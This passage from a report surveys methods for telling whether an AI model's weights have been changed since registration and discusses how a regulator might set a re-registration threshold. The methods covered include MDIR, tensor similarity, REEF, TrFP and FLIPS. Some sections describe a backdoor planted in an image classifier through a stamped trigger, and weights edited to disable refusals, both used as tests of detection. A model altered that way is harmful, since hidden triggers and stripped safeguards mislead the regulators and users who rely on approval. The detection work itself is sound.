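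They tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 896 channels. They gave the model a new vocabulary, reset its embedding matrix to zero, kept all the other weights and continued training. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was only 94.5, so the test found no significant match. After 3.3 billion tokens, c had reached 180 and p was 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. By 12 billion tokens, c was 326 and p was 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. An inspector who compared only the embeddings could therefore fail to recognize a model derived from the anchor if its vocabulary had recently been replaced. MDIR can also compare other matrices.

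The formula leaves out a constant factor, which hardly matters for numbers this small. The assumption about unrelated models matters more, because the p-values would be far too low if separate training runs tended to produce similar arrangements. Zhang and Goldstein checked this by training four small models, using two random starting points and two datasets. Models with the same starting point matched strongly even when trained on different data, while those with different starting points showed no significant match even when trained on the same data.

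MDIR therefore tests whether two models began from the same weights, even if those weights were random. The p-value can be tiny even if the weights have changed a lot since then. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise to the embeddings of Llama-3.2-3B that was as large as the weights themselves, the model's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 54% to 26%, about what guessing would achieve, but the match strength stayed at 99% of its maximum.

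Zhang and Goldstein compared MDIR with earlier methods on LeafBench and listed what each can do:

| | MDIR | Yoon and colleagues' method | HuRef | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on LeafBench | 100% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 89.2% |
| Handles different numbers of channels | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Handles different vocabularies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shows which layers correspond | Yes | No | No | Partly |
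| Works without running the models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives a p-value | Yes | No | No | No |

The comparison leaves out AWM. Any threshold for p between 0.001 and 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ would have classified every pair correctly, so the method needs no tuning on known examples. HuRef's 99.2% suggests that LeafBench is an easier test than Zeng and colleagues' set of pairs, which contains more heavily altered models.

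### One standard version of each network

Ideally, a registry would store each network in a canonical form, a single standard version shared by all networks that are equivalent under the symmetries. Two inspectors could then convert their copies to this form and subtract the weights, or even compare hashes.

Rescaling is easy to standardise. Kutomanov divides each hidden unit's incoming weights and bias (a constant the unit adds) by the norm of its incoming weights, then multiplies its outgoing weights by that norm. The rescaled unit with incoming weights (10, 0) and output weight 0.2 returns to incoming weights (1, 0) and output weight 2.

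Choosing a standard order is harder. A program could sort the units by their biases, for example, but a tiny update might swap two units with biases of 0.300 and 0.301. A position-by-position comparison would then show two large changes. Sorting by weights or by average activity has the same problem.

Kutomanov instead describes each unit by its activation region, the set of inputs for which it gives a positive output. In the two-unit network, one unit is active when x₁ is positive and the other when x₂ is positive. Of the four inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), both units are active for one and at least one unit is active for three. The Jaccard similarity of their activation regions on these inputs is therefore 1/3, and the distance is 2/3. Positive rescaling doesn't change the regions, and small changes to the weights usually change them only slightly.

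The method records which inputs, out of many samples, activate each unit and condenses each record into a short sketch. It then uses the Hungarian algorithm to match the units of two networks. The distance between two layers is the average distance between matched units. The algorithm orders units only in relation to a second network, so it doesn't produce a standard file that a registry could hash, although Kutomanov presents the result as a canonical form. A registry could store the sketches.

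The experiment used two networks with 32 hidden units each, trained separately to tell whether a point lies inside an ellipse. Both were about 99% accurate. Kutomanov gives the distance between their hidden layers as 0.170 using sketches and 0.156 using the full records. But the distances the paper lists for the 32 matched pairs average 0.180 and 0.183, so the summary figures appear to be wrong. Four of the 32 units were also matched differently using sketches than using the full records.

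Either way, the score was fairly low for two networks with no shared training. This suggests the method measures similarity of function more than lineage. It would also miss some changes in function. For example, if the output weights in the two-unit example changed from (2, −1) to (2, 1), both activation regions would stay the same and the distance between the hidden layers would still be zero.

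### Changing the architecture to suit the metric

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, set three criteria for a good similarity measure. It should depend only on the model, not on a choice of test data, give the same result for any two sets of weights that compute the same function, and be fast enough for large networks. They argue that today's standard architectures don't seem to allow a measure that meets all three, so they change the architecture.

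Their networks have no ReLU or similar function. Each layer multiplies pairs of weighted sums together, so the whole network computes a polynomial, an expression built only from additions and multiplications. A unit that multiplies x₁ by x₂ can store the weights (1, 0) for one sum and (0, 1) for the other, or the reverse. The two versions correspond to different tables of coefficients:

(0 1; 0 0) and (0 0; 1 0)

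where the semicolon separates the rows. Their cosine similarity is zero. Averaging each table with its transpose turns both into (0 ½; ½ 0), with a cosine similarity of 1. A polynomial has exactly one symmetrical table of this kind, so comparing these tables amounts to comparing the functions.

The resulting measure, tensor similarity, equals

sim(A, B) = E[A(x) · B(x)] / √(E[‖A(x)‖²] × E[‖B(x)‖²])

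where A(x) and B(x) are the two models' outputs and E is the average over all inputs drawn from a standard bell curve. The software computes this average exactly from the weights, layer by layer, without running any inputs. For example, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂ + x₁² have a similarity of 0.5. The score is 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure by training an image classifier to read house numbers and then adding a backdoor. They stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelled those images as 9. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 81%. To see how clearly each metric registered the change, they took the average similarity between saved versions from the same side of the change and subtracted the average similarity between versions from opposite sides:

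| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Plain cosine similarity of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images stamped with the diamond worked best, but an inspector would have to know about the diamond in advance. Tensor similarity could be used without knowing this, and it indicated which output had changed. In a small language model with two attention layers, it showed sharper transitions between stages of training than the other metrics did.

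These results make tensor similarity attractive for regulation, but it can't be applied to ordinary ReLU networks or to Llama-type models. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that polynomial networks can perform about as well as standard ones, but a regulator would still have to persuade developers to build them. The measure also treats a model and a copy with doubled outputs as identical, although doubling a language model's final scores would make it choose the most likely next word more often.

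### When the architecture itself changes

Matching units within a layer doesn't help if the layers no longer correspond. SOLAR-10.7B's 48 layers were built from the first 24 of Mistral-7B's 32 layers followed by the last 24. MDIR recovered this arrangement by comparing the value matrices. Mistral's layers 9 to 24 occur twice in SOLAR, so a one-to-one matching would leave 16 of SOLAR's layers unmatched. AWM matches layers one-to-one when two models have different numbers of layers, and GhostSpec also requires the matches to stay in order.

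A more general approach represents the architecture as a graph, with nodes for the parts of the network and lines for the connections between them. *Graph-Embedded Structure-Aware Perceptual Hashing for Neural Network Protection and Piracy Detection*, a 2025 conference paper by Liu, Chen and colleagues, applies this approach to image models. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, connecting each input directly to each output would take 16.8 million lines. The paper's method routes the connections through an intermediate node, which reduces the number of lines to 8,192.

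A graph neural network then turns the result into a 128-bit structure hash. In training, it learned to give two graphs similar hashes if one had at most 5% more nodes, all in the same layers, and different hashes if one had more extra nodes than that or new layers. Another network produces a 50-bit hash of the weights, and a final layer merges the two hashes into a single 100-bit hash.

Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 random pairs of unrelated models. Including the structure reduced false matches to 2.7%, from 9.5% with an earlier method that used only the weights. At the same threshold, a distance of 0.1, the combined hash also recognised every fine-tuned and pruned copy. The pruned copies had lost between 10% and 90% of their weights, yet none had a distance above about 0.013. This tolerance is useful for finding pirated copies, but a regulator would probably want to review a model that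 had lost 90% of its weights.

*An In-Depth Study on Deep Learning Model Cloning* (2026) offers a vocabulary for these cases, with three types of clone:

- Type-1 clones are identical models.
- Type-2 clones have the same structure but fine-tuned weights.
- Type-3 clones have a partly modified structure but are still similar to the original.

SHA-256 hashes can identify Type-1 clones and parameter-wise distance suits Type-2 clones, but detecting Type-3 clones requires a method that can compare models with different structures. The paper's tool, MCDetector, compares standardised graphs of the two models' calculations. It separately compares statistics of their weights, without matching individual units.

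### What the extra knowledge costs

Architecture-aware comparisons often take little computing time. AWM compares two models in under 30 seconds on a single consumer graphics card, and MDIR handles only one pair of matrices at a time. Kutomanov's method needs more computation because it runs sample inputs through every layer. The two-input experiment used 16,000 samples, but in theory the method needs one to ten million for larger layers.

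The rules are a bigger burden, because each type of component has its own symmetries:

| Component | Changes that leave the output the same |
|---|---|
| Hidden layer with ReLU | Reordering units; rescaling any unit by a positive factor |
| Llama-type feed-forward block | Reordering units; rescaling the "up" weights if the "down" weights compensate |
| Channels with RMS normalisation | Reordering channels; changing their signs; rescaling all of them together |
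| Query and key matrices with rotary position encoding | Rotating certain pairs of rows by the same angle in both matrices |

A rule for one component can be wrong for another. Llama-type models use a function called SiLU in place of ReLU, and SiLU(cz) does not generally equal c SiLU(z). Applying Kutomanov's rescaling to the gate weights, which feed into SiLU, would therefore change what the model does. Someone would have to write and check new rules whenever developers adopted a new component, whereas LZJD would work without modification.

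With more steps, there are also more ways for two honest inspectors to get different results. One is the choice between the ordinary formula for CKA and the bias-corrected version that AWM uses. For fine-tuned models, Zeng and colleagues found that related pairs scored 356 standard deviations above the unrelated average with the corrected version, but only 18 with the ordinary one. Liu and colleagues' hash depends on the weights of the networks that compute it, so inspectors who trained their own versions would get hashes that couldn't be compared. As with the fuzzy hashes, a regulator would need to specify the exact program, and inspectors could check their copies of it on a set of test models with expected scores.

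## Which changes does each kind of metric catch or miss?

No published study seems to run all four kinds of metric on the same set of changed models. The closest is a paper on model lineage, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu et al., October 2026), which compares six methods on 56 language models. Two of them, parameter cosine similarity (PCS) and HuRef's invariants, use only the weights. The other four, including REEF and the paper's own method, TrFP, run the models on sample inputs and compare their activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. None of the six is a file-level score or a layer-wise summary of the weights, so evidence on those has to come from other sources.

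### Six methods on 56 models

Tang and colleagues collected eight models from each of seven model families, including fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions. They compared the base model and the instruction-tuned model of each family with every other model in the collection, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a match.

| Method | Average score, related pairs | Average score, unrelated pairs | Related pairs accepted | Unrelated pairs rejected |
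|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| HuRef invariants | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| TrFP | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

The PCS figures leave out the quantised models, because the program could not compare their stored integers with ordinary weights.

A regulator can learn more from tests that each cover one kind of change. In the fine-tuning test, Tang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with the same six derived models that SELF's designers used. The distance column below was calculated for this report as √(2 − 2 × PCS), which equals the relative distance if both models' weights have the same norm, as assumed here.

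| Derived model | Further training, in tokens | PCS | Implied distance | HuRef invariants | REEF | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance-7B | 5 million | 0.9980 | 6% | 0.9943 | 0.9978 | 0.9996 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 370 million | 0.9986 | 5% | 0.9941 | 0.9997 | 0.9998 |
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | 0.9996 | 3% | 0.9993 | 0.9998 | 0.9999 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 13 billion | 0.9276 | 38% | 0.4626 | 0.9993 | 0.9995 |
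| Code Llama 7B | 500 billion | 0.5333 | 97% | 0.0175 | 0.9950 | 0.9993 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion | 0.5081 | 99% | 0.0159 | 0.9979 | 0.9995 |

PCS and HuRef's invariants clearly separate the three lightly trained models from the three heavily trained ones, but neither follows the number of training tokens exactly. For example, the finance model had the least training of the six, yet its weights changed about twice as much as WizardMath's.

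These PCS figures conflict with older ones. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ran nearly the same test and reported a PCS of 0.025 for WizardMath, which would make it look unrelated to Llama 2. The difference may come from how the programs lined up the weights. *REEF* describes flattening all of a model's weights into vectors and comparing those directly. Even one extra vocabulary entry in a derived model would shift every later weight in its vector out of position. Tang and colleagues aligned corresponding parameters before comparing them, as did *AttnDiff* (2026), another lineage paper. A regulation that specified only "cosine similarity of the weights" would therefore allow scores of both 0.025 and 0.9996 for the same two models.

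Tang and colleagues tested pruning on the Sheared-LLaMA models, which are versions of Llama-2-7B cut down to 1.3 or 2.7 billion weights. PCS fell to between 0.02 and 0.03, no higher than for unrelated models. HuRef's invariants scored 0.29 to 0.57, and TrFP scored at least 0.88. On TrFP, the instruction-tuned 2.7-billion-weight model scored 0.9996 against Llama 2, while the model it was fine-tuned from scored only 0.91. This result needs checking, because fine-tuning a pruned model would not normally bring it closer to the original.

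Pruning that only sets weights to zero has a much smaller effect on PCS, because the remaining weights keep their positions. Zhang and colleagues measured a PCS of 0.956 to 0.962 for three models pruned this way. If the weights are normally distributed, zeroing the half with the smallest magnitudes gives a similar cosine, 0.96, and a relative distance of 27%.

In the quantisation test, HuRef's invariants scored 0.98 and 0.999 for two models but 0.007 for the third, OLMo-2-7B. Tang and colleagues call this instability but don't explain it. Rounding alone seems unlikely to be the cause, since it barely affected the other two scores. TrFP scores for the three models were between 0.83 and 0.92, compared with 0.9995 for Llemma, which had 700 billion tokens of further training. TrFP was therefore more sensitive to rounding, which usually changes behaviour little, than to that further training.

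The merging test used EvoLLM-JP-7B, whose developers combined the weights of three models. Against each of the three, PCS was about 0.999, HuRef's invariants were 0.93 to 0.95, and TrFP was 0.80 to 0.81. With PCS this high, the three models must also be close to one another, with cosines of at least 0.99. Merging less similar models would presumably lower the score.

### The four kinds of metric, change by change

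The next table combines these results with those in earlier sections. Entries marked "measured" come from tests on real models, and those marked "inferred" follow from how the metric works. All the file-level entries are inferred.

| Change | File-level | Parameter-wise | Layer-wise summary | Architecture-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving in another format, same values | Inferred: can be large | Inferred: none after decoding | Inferred: none, if computed from decoded weights | Inferred: none |
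| Lower precision, FP32 to BF16 | Inferred: large | Inferred: distance under 0.2% | Inferred: statistics barely move, hashes change | Inferred: very small |
| Quantisation | Inferred: near the chance level | Inferred: distance about 0.7% at 8 bits | Measured by Zhang, Xu and Zheng: SELF distance 0.004, far below the threshold of 24 | Measured by Tang and colleagues: HuRef 0.98 and 0.999, but 0.007 for one model |
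| Light fine-tuning | Inferred: possibly large | Measured by Tang and colleagues: cosine 0.998 to 0.9996 | Measured by Zhang, Xu and Zheng: SELF distance 0.5 to 0.9 | Measured by Tang and colleagues: HuRef 0.994 to 0.999 |
| Merged adapter | Inferred: depends on the share of tensors affected | Inferred: small distance, many changed weights | Inferred: hashes show which tensors changed | Inferred: small, if the method uses those tensors |
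| Long continued training | Inferred: near the chance level | Measured by Tang and colleagues: cosine 0.93 down to 0.51 | Measured by Zhang, Xu and Zheng: SELF distance 1.2 to 12.7 | Measured by Tang and colleagues: HuRef 0.46 down to 0.02 |
| Pruning | Inferred: large | Measured by Zhang and colleagues: cosine 0.96 after zeroing. Measured by Tang and colleagues: 0.02 to 0.03 after cutting | Measured by Wang, Ma and colleagues: GhostSpec 0.89 after cutting | Measured by Tang and colleagues: HuRef 0.29 to 0.57 after cutting |
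| Added or removed layers | Inferred: moderate, since the other tensors keep their bytes | Inferred: no valid score until someone matches the layers | Inferred: GhostSpec's score leaves out unmatched layers | Measured by Zhang and Goldstein: MDIR shows which layers correspond |
| Merging with another model | Inferred: large | Measured by Tang and colleagues: cosine 0.999 for close relatives | Measured by Zhang and colleagues: tail-index similarity 0.80 to 0.87 | Measured by Tang and colleagues: HuRef 0.93 to 0.95 |
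| Reordered neurons | Inferred: large | Measured by Tang and colleagues: cosine 0.04 to 0.78 | Inferred: norms and singular values stay the same, hashes change | Measured by Tang and colleagues: HuRef 1.000 |
| Independent training | Inferred: chance level, which nobody has measured | Measured by Tang and colleagues: average cosine 0.03 | Measured by Zhang and colleagues: tail-index similarity 0.92 for one pair | Measured by Tang and colleagues: average HuRef score 0.003 |

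Parameter-wise distance is the most useful single metric for checking a registered model. It stays small when only the storage format changes and grows as training changes the weights. Its main weaknesses are reordering and changes of shape, which require matching the corresponding parts of the two models before computing the distance.

A second metric can show why the first one changed. If the LZJD is large but the cosine is practically 1, someone has probably changed the file format or the precision. If the cosine is low but HuRef's invariants still score 1.000, the neurons are probably in a different order. If both are low, the model has been heavily retrained, has lost much of its structure, or is a different model. HuRef's invariants can't confirm that the whole model is unchanged, because Tang and colleagues computed them from the input embeddings and the last two layers. A change confined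 to the other layers would leave them at 1.000.

### Robust to the changes a regulator needs to see

Researchers designed most of these methods to trace lineage, so the scores are meant to stay high however much a copier retrains the model. TrFP scores 0.9996 after 5 million tokens of further training and 0.9995 after 700 billion, so a regulator can't use these scores to tell whether a model has had further training.

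The published error rates therefore need reinterpreting if the task is to flag fine-tuned models for review. Tang and colleagues count it as a success when TrFP classifies a fine-tuned model as a relative of the original, which it did every time. For flagging, the same result would be a miss rate of 100%. A stricter threshold would not help much. The REEF score was 0.9979 for the 700-billion-token model and 0.9978 for the 5-million-token model, so any threshold that flagged the first would also flag the second.

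*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan et al., 2026) makes the same complaint about methods that identify a model from its outputs. In its tests, LLMmap, a leading method of this type, generally still identified a model as the original after the model's weights had been edited to disable refusals of harmful requests. The edited model does descend from the original, but it lacks a safeguard that a regulator may have relied on when approving the original.

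Their own method, FLIPS, is designed to detect such differences. It prompts a model to write a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun". Language models are poor at producing random sequences, and their mistakes vary with the weights and the settings. FLIPS computes 57 statistics from each sequence and passes them to a trained classifier. Richardeau and colleagues tested it on 237 configurations of 25 models, which differed in quantisation, temperature (how random the choice of words is) and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). With 32 queries, FLIPS identified the right configuration 77% of the time. LLMmap was right at most 33% of the time, even after retraining on the same configurations.

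FLIPS was much weaker on configurations missing from its database. It recognised 41% of them as new, and only 23% of the configurations it flagged as new actually were. A registered model that someone has quietly modified would also be missing, since the regulator has no sample of the modified version. For 91% of the missing configurations, the closest known one differed in only one respect, so the method has most trouble with the small changes it is meant to find.

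### REEF and the comparison of activations

Comparing activations is the main alternative to comparing weights. REEF runs both models on the same 200 questions and records the activations at layer 18 for the last token of each question. This gives each model a matrix with one row per question, and REEF compares the two matrices with CKA, which AWM applies to weights. The rows need no matching because both models received the same questions.

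Zhang and colleagues reported that, at layer 18, REEF gave models derived from Llama-2-7B an average score of 0.997 and unrelated models 0.22. They also removed up to 27 of Llama 2's 32 layers, and REEF still recognised the model.

Some of the paper's other figures are doubtful. The REEF scores for three pruned models (0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991) are identical to those for three unrelated merging tests. In the reordering test, a method that compares only the models' outputs scored 0. A reordering that preserves the network's function can't change its outputs, so the test must have altered something else.

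Tang and colleagues got a very different result for unrelated models, an average of 0.73, and identified two problems. One is a bias in CKA. When they generated two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, CKA gave them a similarity of 0.976.

This happens because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. When there are far more dimensions than samples, both of the dot-product tables that CKA compares have large numbers on the diagonal, where each vector meets itself, and comparatively small ones everywhere else. The tables look alike although the data have nothing in common. For random data with n samples and d dimensions, the score works out at roughly

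d / (d + n)

which gives 8,192/8,392 = 0.976. At 4,096 dimensions, it would take about 37,000 samples to bring the chance score down to 0.1. A corrected formula that leaves out the diagonal is much more practical, and it lowered the score in the experiment from 0.976 to 0.001.

Separately trained models still score as similar after the correction. Tang and colleagues compared seven such models with the corrected formula, and every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80. When they gave the same seven architectures random weights, most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54, so the shared design explains part of the similarity and training adds more. They suggest that models trained on similar text for similar tasks come to represent it in similar ways.

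In practice, this convergence matters more than the bias. In a test of 14 models with REEF's own settings, the correction lowered the average score of unrelated pairs only from 0.718 to 0.646. Related pairs averaged 0.801, and the two groups' scores overlapped. For example, Qwen3-1.7B scored higher against the separately trained Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than against its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

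REEF scores still carry some information about lineage. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran REEF on 34 models and ranked the candidate sources of 22 derived models. The true source came first in 15 cases and in the top three in 21. A related pair scored higher than an unrelated one about 95% of the time. The rerun standardised each activation channel before applying CKA, and differences in such preparation may explain some of the disagreement between papers. Ranking helps an investigator who has several candidate sources to compare, but it is less useful to an inspector who has only one pair of models and must interpret a single score, such as 0.7.

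### Two other ways to use activations

TrFP looks at how the activations change from one layer to the next. For each input and layer it records three numbers:

- the size of the layer's update, divided by the size of the activations before it
- how much that ratio differs from the previous layer's
- the straight-line distance from the starting point

Suppose a model has two channels and its activations go from (3, 4) to (6, 8) and then to (6, 3). The second layer's update is (0, −5), which has a length of 5. The activations before it had a length of 10, so the ratio is 0.5. The first layer's ratio was 5/5 = 1, so the difference is −0.5. The distance from the start is the length of (3, −1), or about 3.2. Swapping the two channels throughout would leave the ratio, difference and distance the same, so TrFP doesn't have to match channels.

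With 200 inputs and 32 layers, this comes to 19,200 numbers, or about 77 KB, which a registry could easily store. TrFP then standardises the numbers and averages the cosine similarities between two models. The inputs would have to stay secret, because when Tang and colleagues trained models to lower the score, it collapsed on the inputs used in that training but stayed above 0.5 on a private set.

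*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from brain imaging. It runs each model on ten text samples and uses independent component analysis to find 64 groups of neurons that tend to be active together. It then averages each group's activity at every token and correlates these averages with those of every group in the other model. The score is the largest of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 correlations.

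FNF handled added layers better than REEF. SOLAR-10.7B, built from overlapping parts of Mistral-7B, scored 0.57 against Mistral with FNF and 0.32 with CKA. Two models that share Llama 2's architecture but were trained separately scored 0.21 and 0.30. After Liu and colleagues pruned half the weights from two models, the scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.97. The margin over unrelated pairs is thin, because those pairs reached 0.38 and picking the largest of 4,096 correlations tends to raise every score. The score is also a poor guide to the amount of retraining. Vicuna scored 0.60 against Llama 2's chat model after 370 million tokens, while Llemma scored 0.83 after 700 billion.

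The two papers also disagree about which models are related. Liu and colleagues treat the different sizes of Qwen2.5 as one family and present a score of 0.54 between the 7B and 3B models as a success. Tang and colleagues count Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B as unrelated because neither derives from the other. The same scores could therefore lead a method to pass one paper's test and fail the other's.

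### How much does structural distance say about behaviour?

A small distance between two models' weights is very weak evidence that they behave alike. Vicuna is a chat assistant and Llama-2-7B is a base model that continues whatever text it receives, yet the cosine similarity between their weights is 0.9986. WizardMath, which was trained to solve mathematical problems, scores 0.9996. A rule that accepted any model with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 would accept both as unchanged versions of Llama 2.

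Editing a model's weights to disable refusals removes a safety behaviour but leaves most of the model's abilities in place. The backdoor that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues added to an image classifier didn't affect its performance on ordinary images at all. Richardeau and colleagues cite studies in which quantisation increased stereotyping or harmful answers. Rounding weights to 8 bits moves them by less than 1%, so a regulator could miss such effects even with a strict limit on weight distance.

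Large distances can also be misleading. Tang and colleagues reordered the feed-forward units, attention channels and hidden channels of Llama-3.1-8B, which left its outputs unchanged apart from tiny rounding differences. PCS fell to 0.04, about the same as for an unrelated model.

Behaviour can also change while the weights stay as registered. One study that Richardeau and colleagues cite found that raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 could shift benchmark scores by up to 10%. In other studies they cite, a system prompt made the same model safer or more harmful. No metric in the table above would detect these changes, because the model file is identical, so an inspector would have to check the settings separately.

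Gao and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They distinguish structural divergence, a change in the stored weights, from semantic drift, a change in what the model does. LZJD is meant to detect structural divergence. They say that evaluating semantic drift requires methods designed for each field of use, which are outside the scope of their proposal.

This fairly answers anyone who expected LZJD to measure safety, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the framework, in which a model that stays within the threshold keeps its registered identity and, with it, its "pass" status. An authority that lets the old test results stand for a slightly changed model is assuming that the model still behaves much as it did when tested, and Gao and colleagues themselves say that the score provides no evidence for this. The authority could avoid the problem by repeating a few important tests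 after every update, including updates that pass the structural check.

### Can function or structure identify a model?

Some researchers doubt that a trained model has a natural identity. Glukhov (2026) argues in *Position* that neither a model's behaviour nor its internal structure can settle whether it is the same as another model.

Testing the behaviour of two models can prove that they are different but not that they are the same, because testers can try only a finite number of inputs and the models may differ on one that was not tried. Glukhov says ordinary software is easier to test because a specification sets out what it should do, and testers can, at least in principle, check all of it.

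Because of the symmetries described in the previous section, countless sets of weights compute the same function. There is no basis in the network itself for calling one of them "the model" rather than another.

Glukhov argues that regulators can't avoid the question of a model's identity by controlling the training process through documentation and audits, because they must still decide when two training runs count as producing the same system. The question has legal weight because the EU AI Act already requires information that allows the "identification and traceability of the AI system".

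The paper recommends that anyone who claims two models are the same state the standard they are using. If the standard is behavioural, they should give the range of inputs and the permitted differences. If it is structural, they should say which differences don't count and how they chose a canonical version of the weights. A quantised model might then count as the same under a behavioural standard and as different under a structural one, without contradiction.

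Two models with identical weights compute the same function when they run on the same software with the same settings, so a matching SHA-256 hash is good evidence that the models are the same. The argument about structure applies only when the weights differ. Because of the symmetries, an inspector can't conclude from that difference alone that the models behave differently.

Matching weights can establish that two models are the same, and a failed behavioural test can establish that they are different. Most updates produce neither result. If a developer lightly fine-tunes a model, the hashes no longer match, and even if the model passes every test the regulator repeats, it may still behave differently elsewhere. The regulator then has to decide how much change to accept.

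## How is a threshold for re-registration set?

To use a distance as a rule for re-registration, someone must choose the threshold above which a changed model has to go back for review. Gao and colleagues leave that choice to the authorities. It requires evidence about the distances that acceptable and unacceptable updates produce, and a judgement about whether it is worse to review an acceptable update or to miss an unacceptable one, because almost any threshold will lead to some mistakes.

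### Calibration on updates that experts have judged

The usual approach is to start with updates for which the right answer is already known:

1. Collect pairs of versions, each consisting of an anchor and a later version, that cover the kinds of update developers really make.
2. Ask experts to decide from test results and documentation whether each update was acceptable or needed a review. They shouldn't see the distance, since it could influence them.
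3. Compute the distance for each pair with the program and number format that inspectors will use.
4. Plot the distances of the acceptable updates and of those that needed review as two histograms.
5. Choose a threshold by comparing the errors on each side, and check it on pairs that played no part in the choice.

If the two histograms don't overlap, any value between them can serve as the threshold. For distances between weights, they almost certainly overlap. The weights of the mathematics model WizardMath differ from Llama 2's by about 3%. The rough estimate that gave 0.7% for 8-bit rounding gives about 12% for 4-bit rounding. Developers use 4-bit rounding because it usually changes a model's behaviour much less than retraining does, but a single threshold that flagged WizardMath would also flag every 4-bit copy. An authority could set separate thresholds for fine-tuning, quantisation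 and pruning, but inspectors would then need to know which of these the developer had done.

There seems to be no published set of expert-judged pairs for setting a re-registration threshold. The bit-distance threshold of 4 is no substitute, because Wang and colleagues chose it to sort models into families. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment that could provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers would apply one method of changing a model to several models at different strengths, and measure how much each model's capabilities changed. If the strength of the alteration predicted the change in capability, a regulator could convert a limit on capability change into a limit on the strength of the alteration, which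 is easier to measure.

Their example is rounding GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits. For fine-tuning, they list the size of the update and the number of changed parameters as possible measures, so a weight distance would fit the protocol. They have not run the experiment. They also expect each method to need its own study, and note that removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one. The same weight distance could therefore correspond to a large loss of ability or a small gain.

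### What each kind of error costs

Suppose an authority has records of 1,000 updates, 50 of which experts judged to need review. The figures below are invented to illustrate how two thresholds for relative distance might compare.

| | Threshold of 2% | Threshold of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Updates needing review that the threshold flags | 45 | 30 |
| Updates needing review that it misses | 5 | 20 |
| Acceptable updates that it flags | 190 | 19 |
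| Total sent for review | 235 | 49 |
| Share of reviews that were necessary | 19% | 61% |

Overall accuracy is a poor way to choose between the 5% and 2% thresholds. The 5% threshold gives the right result for 961 updates and the 2% threshold for 805, but a rule that never flagged anything would be right for 950.

The harm done by each kind of error is a better guide. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does m units, the total harm is 190 + 5m at the lower threshold and 19 + 20m at the higher one. The two are equal when m is 11.4. An authority that considers a miss more than about 11 times as bad as an unnecessary review should therefore choose the lower threshold, 2%. A miss could easily be that bad for software that recommends drug doses, but this is much less likely for software that recommends films.

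With enough data, the authority can look for the best threshold instead of comparing two. Scale both histograms to the same total area, and let f_R(t) and f_A(t) be their heights at distance t, for updates that needed review and for acceptable ones. If the histograms cross only once, the total cost is lowest where

f_R(t) / f_A(t) = (C_F × N_A) / (C_M × N_R)

Here C_F and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss, and N_A and N_R are the numbers of updates that are acceptable and that need review. With 950 acceptable updates and 50 that need review, the right-hand side equals 1 if a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm. The best threshold is then where the two curves cross.

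These results depend on how common harmful updates are. If only 10 in 1,000 updates needed review and the error rates stayed the same, the 2% threshold would flag 9 of them along with 198 acceptable updates, so only about 4% of the flagged updates would need review. The error rates are also uncertain, since missing 5 out of 50 is consistent with a true miss rate of about 3% to 22%.

A calibrated threshold also goes out of date as training methods change. A limit on the number of changed weights that worked for supervised fine-tuning could be far too high for reinforcement learning, which usually changes fewer weights.

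### Why the anchor has to stay fixed

It might seem simpler to compare each version with the one before it, which the developer is more likely to have at hand. The trouble is that small steps add up. Suppose a developer makes ten updates, each of which moves the weights by 3% of the anchor's norm. If they all go in the same direction, the model ends up 10 × 0.03 = 0.30, or 30%, from the anchor. If each is at right angles to all the others, Pythagoras's theorem gives

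0.03 × √10 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. Real updates probably fall somewhere in between. An average cosine similarity of 0.1 between the updates, for example, would put the model about 13% away.

If each update is compared with the previous version, all ten stay below a 5% threshold in all of these cases. If each is compared with the anchor, the second update is the first to exceed the threshold when all the updates go in the same direction (6%), and the third is the first when they are at right angles (5.2%).

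Unlike having identical weights, being within a threshold is not transitive. If version A is 4% from B and B is 4% from C, then A can be 8% from C. A long enough chain of approved steps could connect a registered model to one that has almost nothing in common with it.

An authority can avoid this by measuring every version against the registered anchor and choosing a new anchor only after a full review, not just a distance check. Even then, two approved versions that are each within 5% of the anchor can be up to 10% from each other, so a customer who switches between them may notice more change than they would expect from a 5% threshold.

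Keeping the original model also lets investigators find out which of the two developers introduced a fault, by running the same test on the base model and the modified one (Hacker and Holweg, 2025, *The regulation of fine-tuning*).

### What EU law counts as a substantial modification

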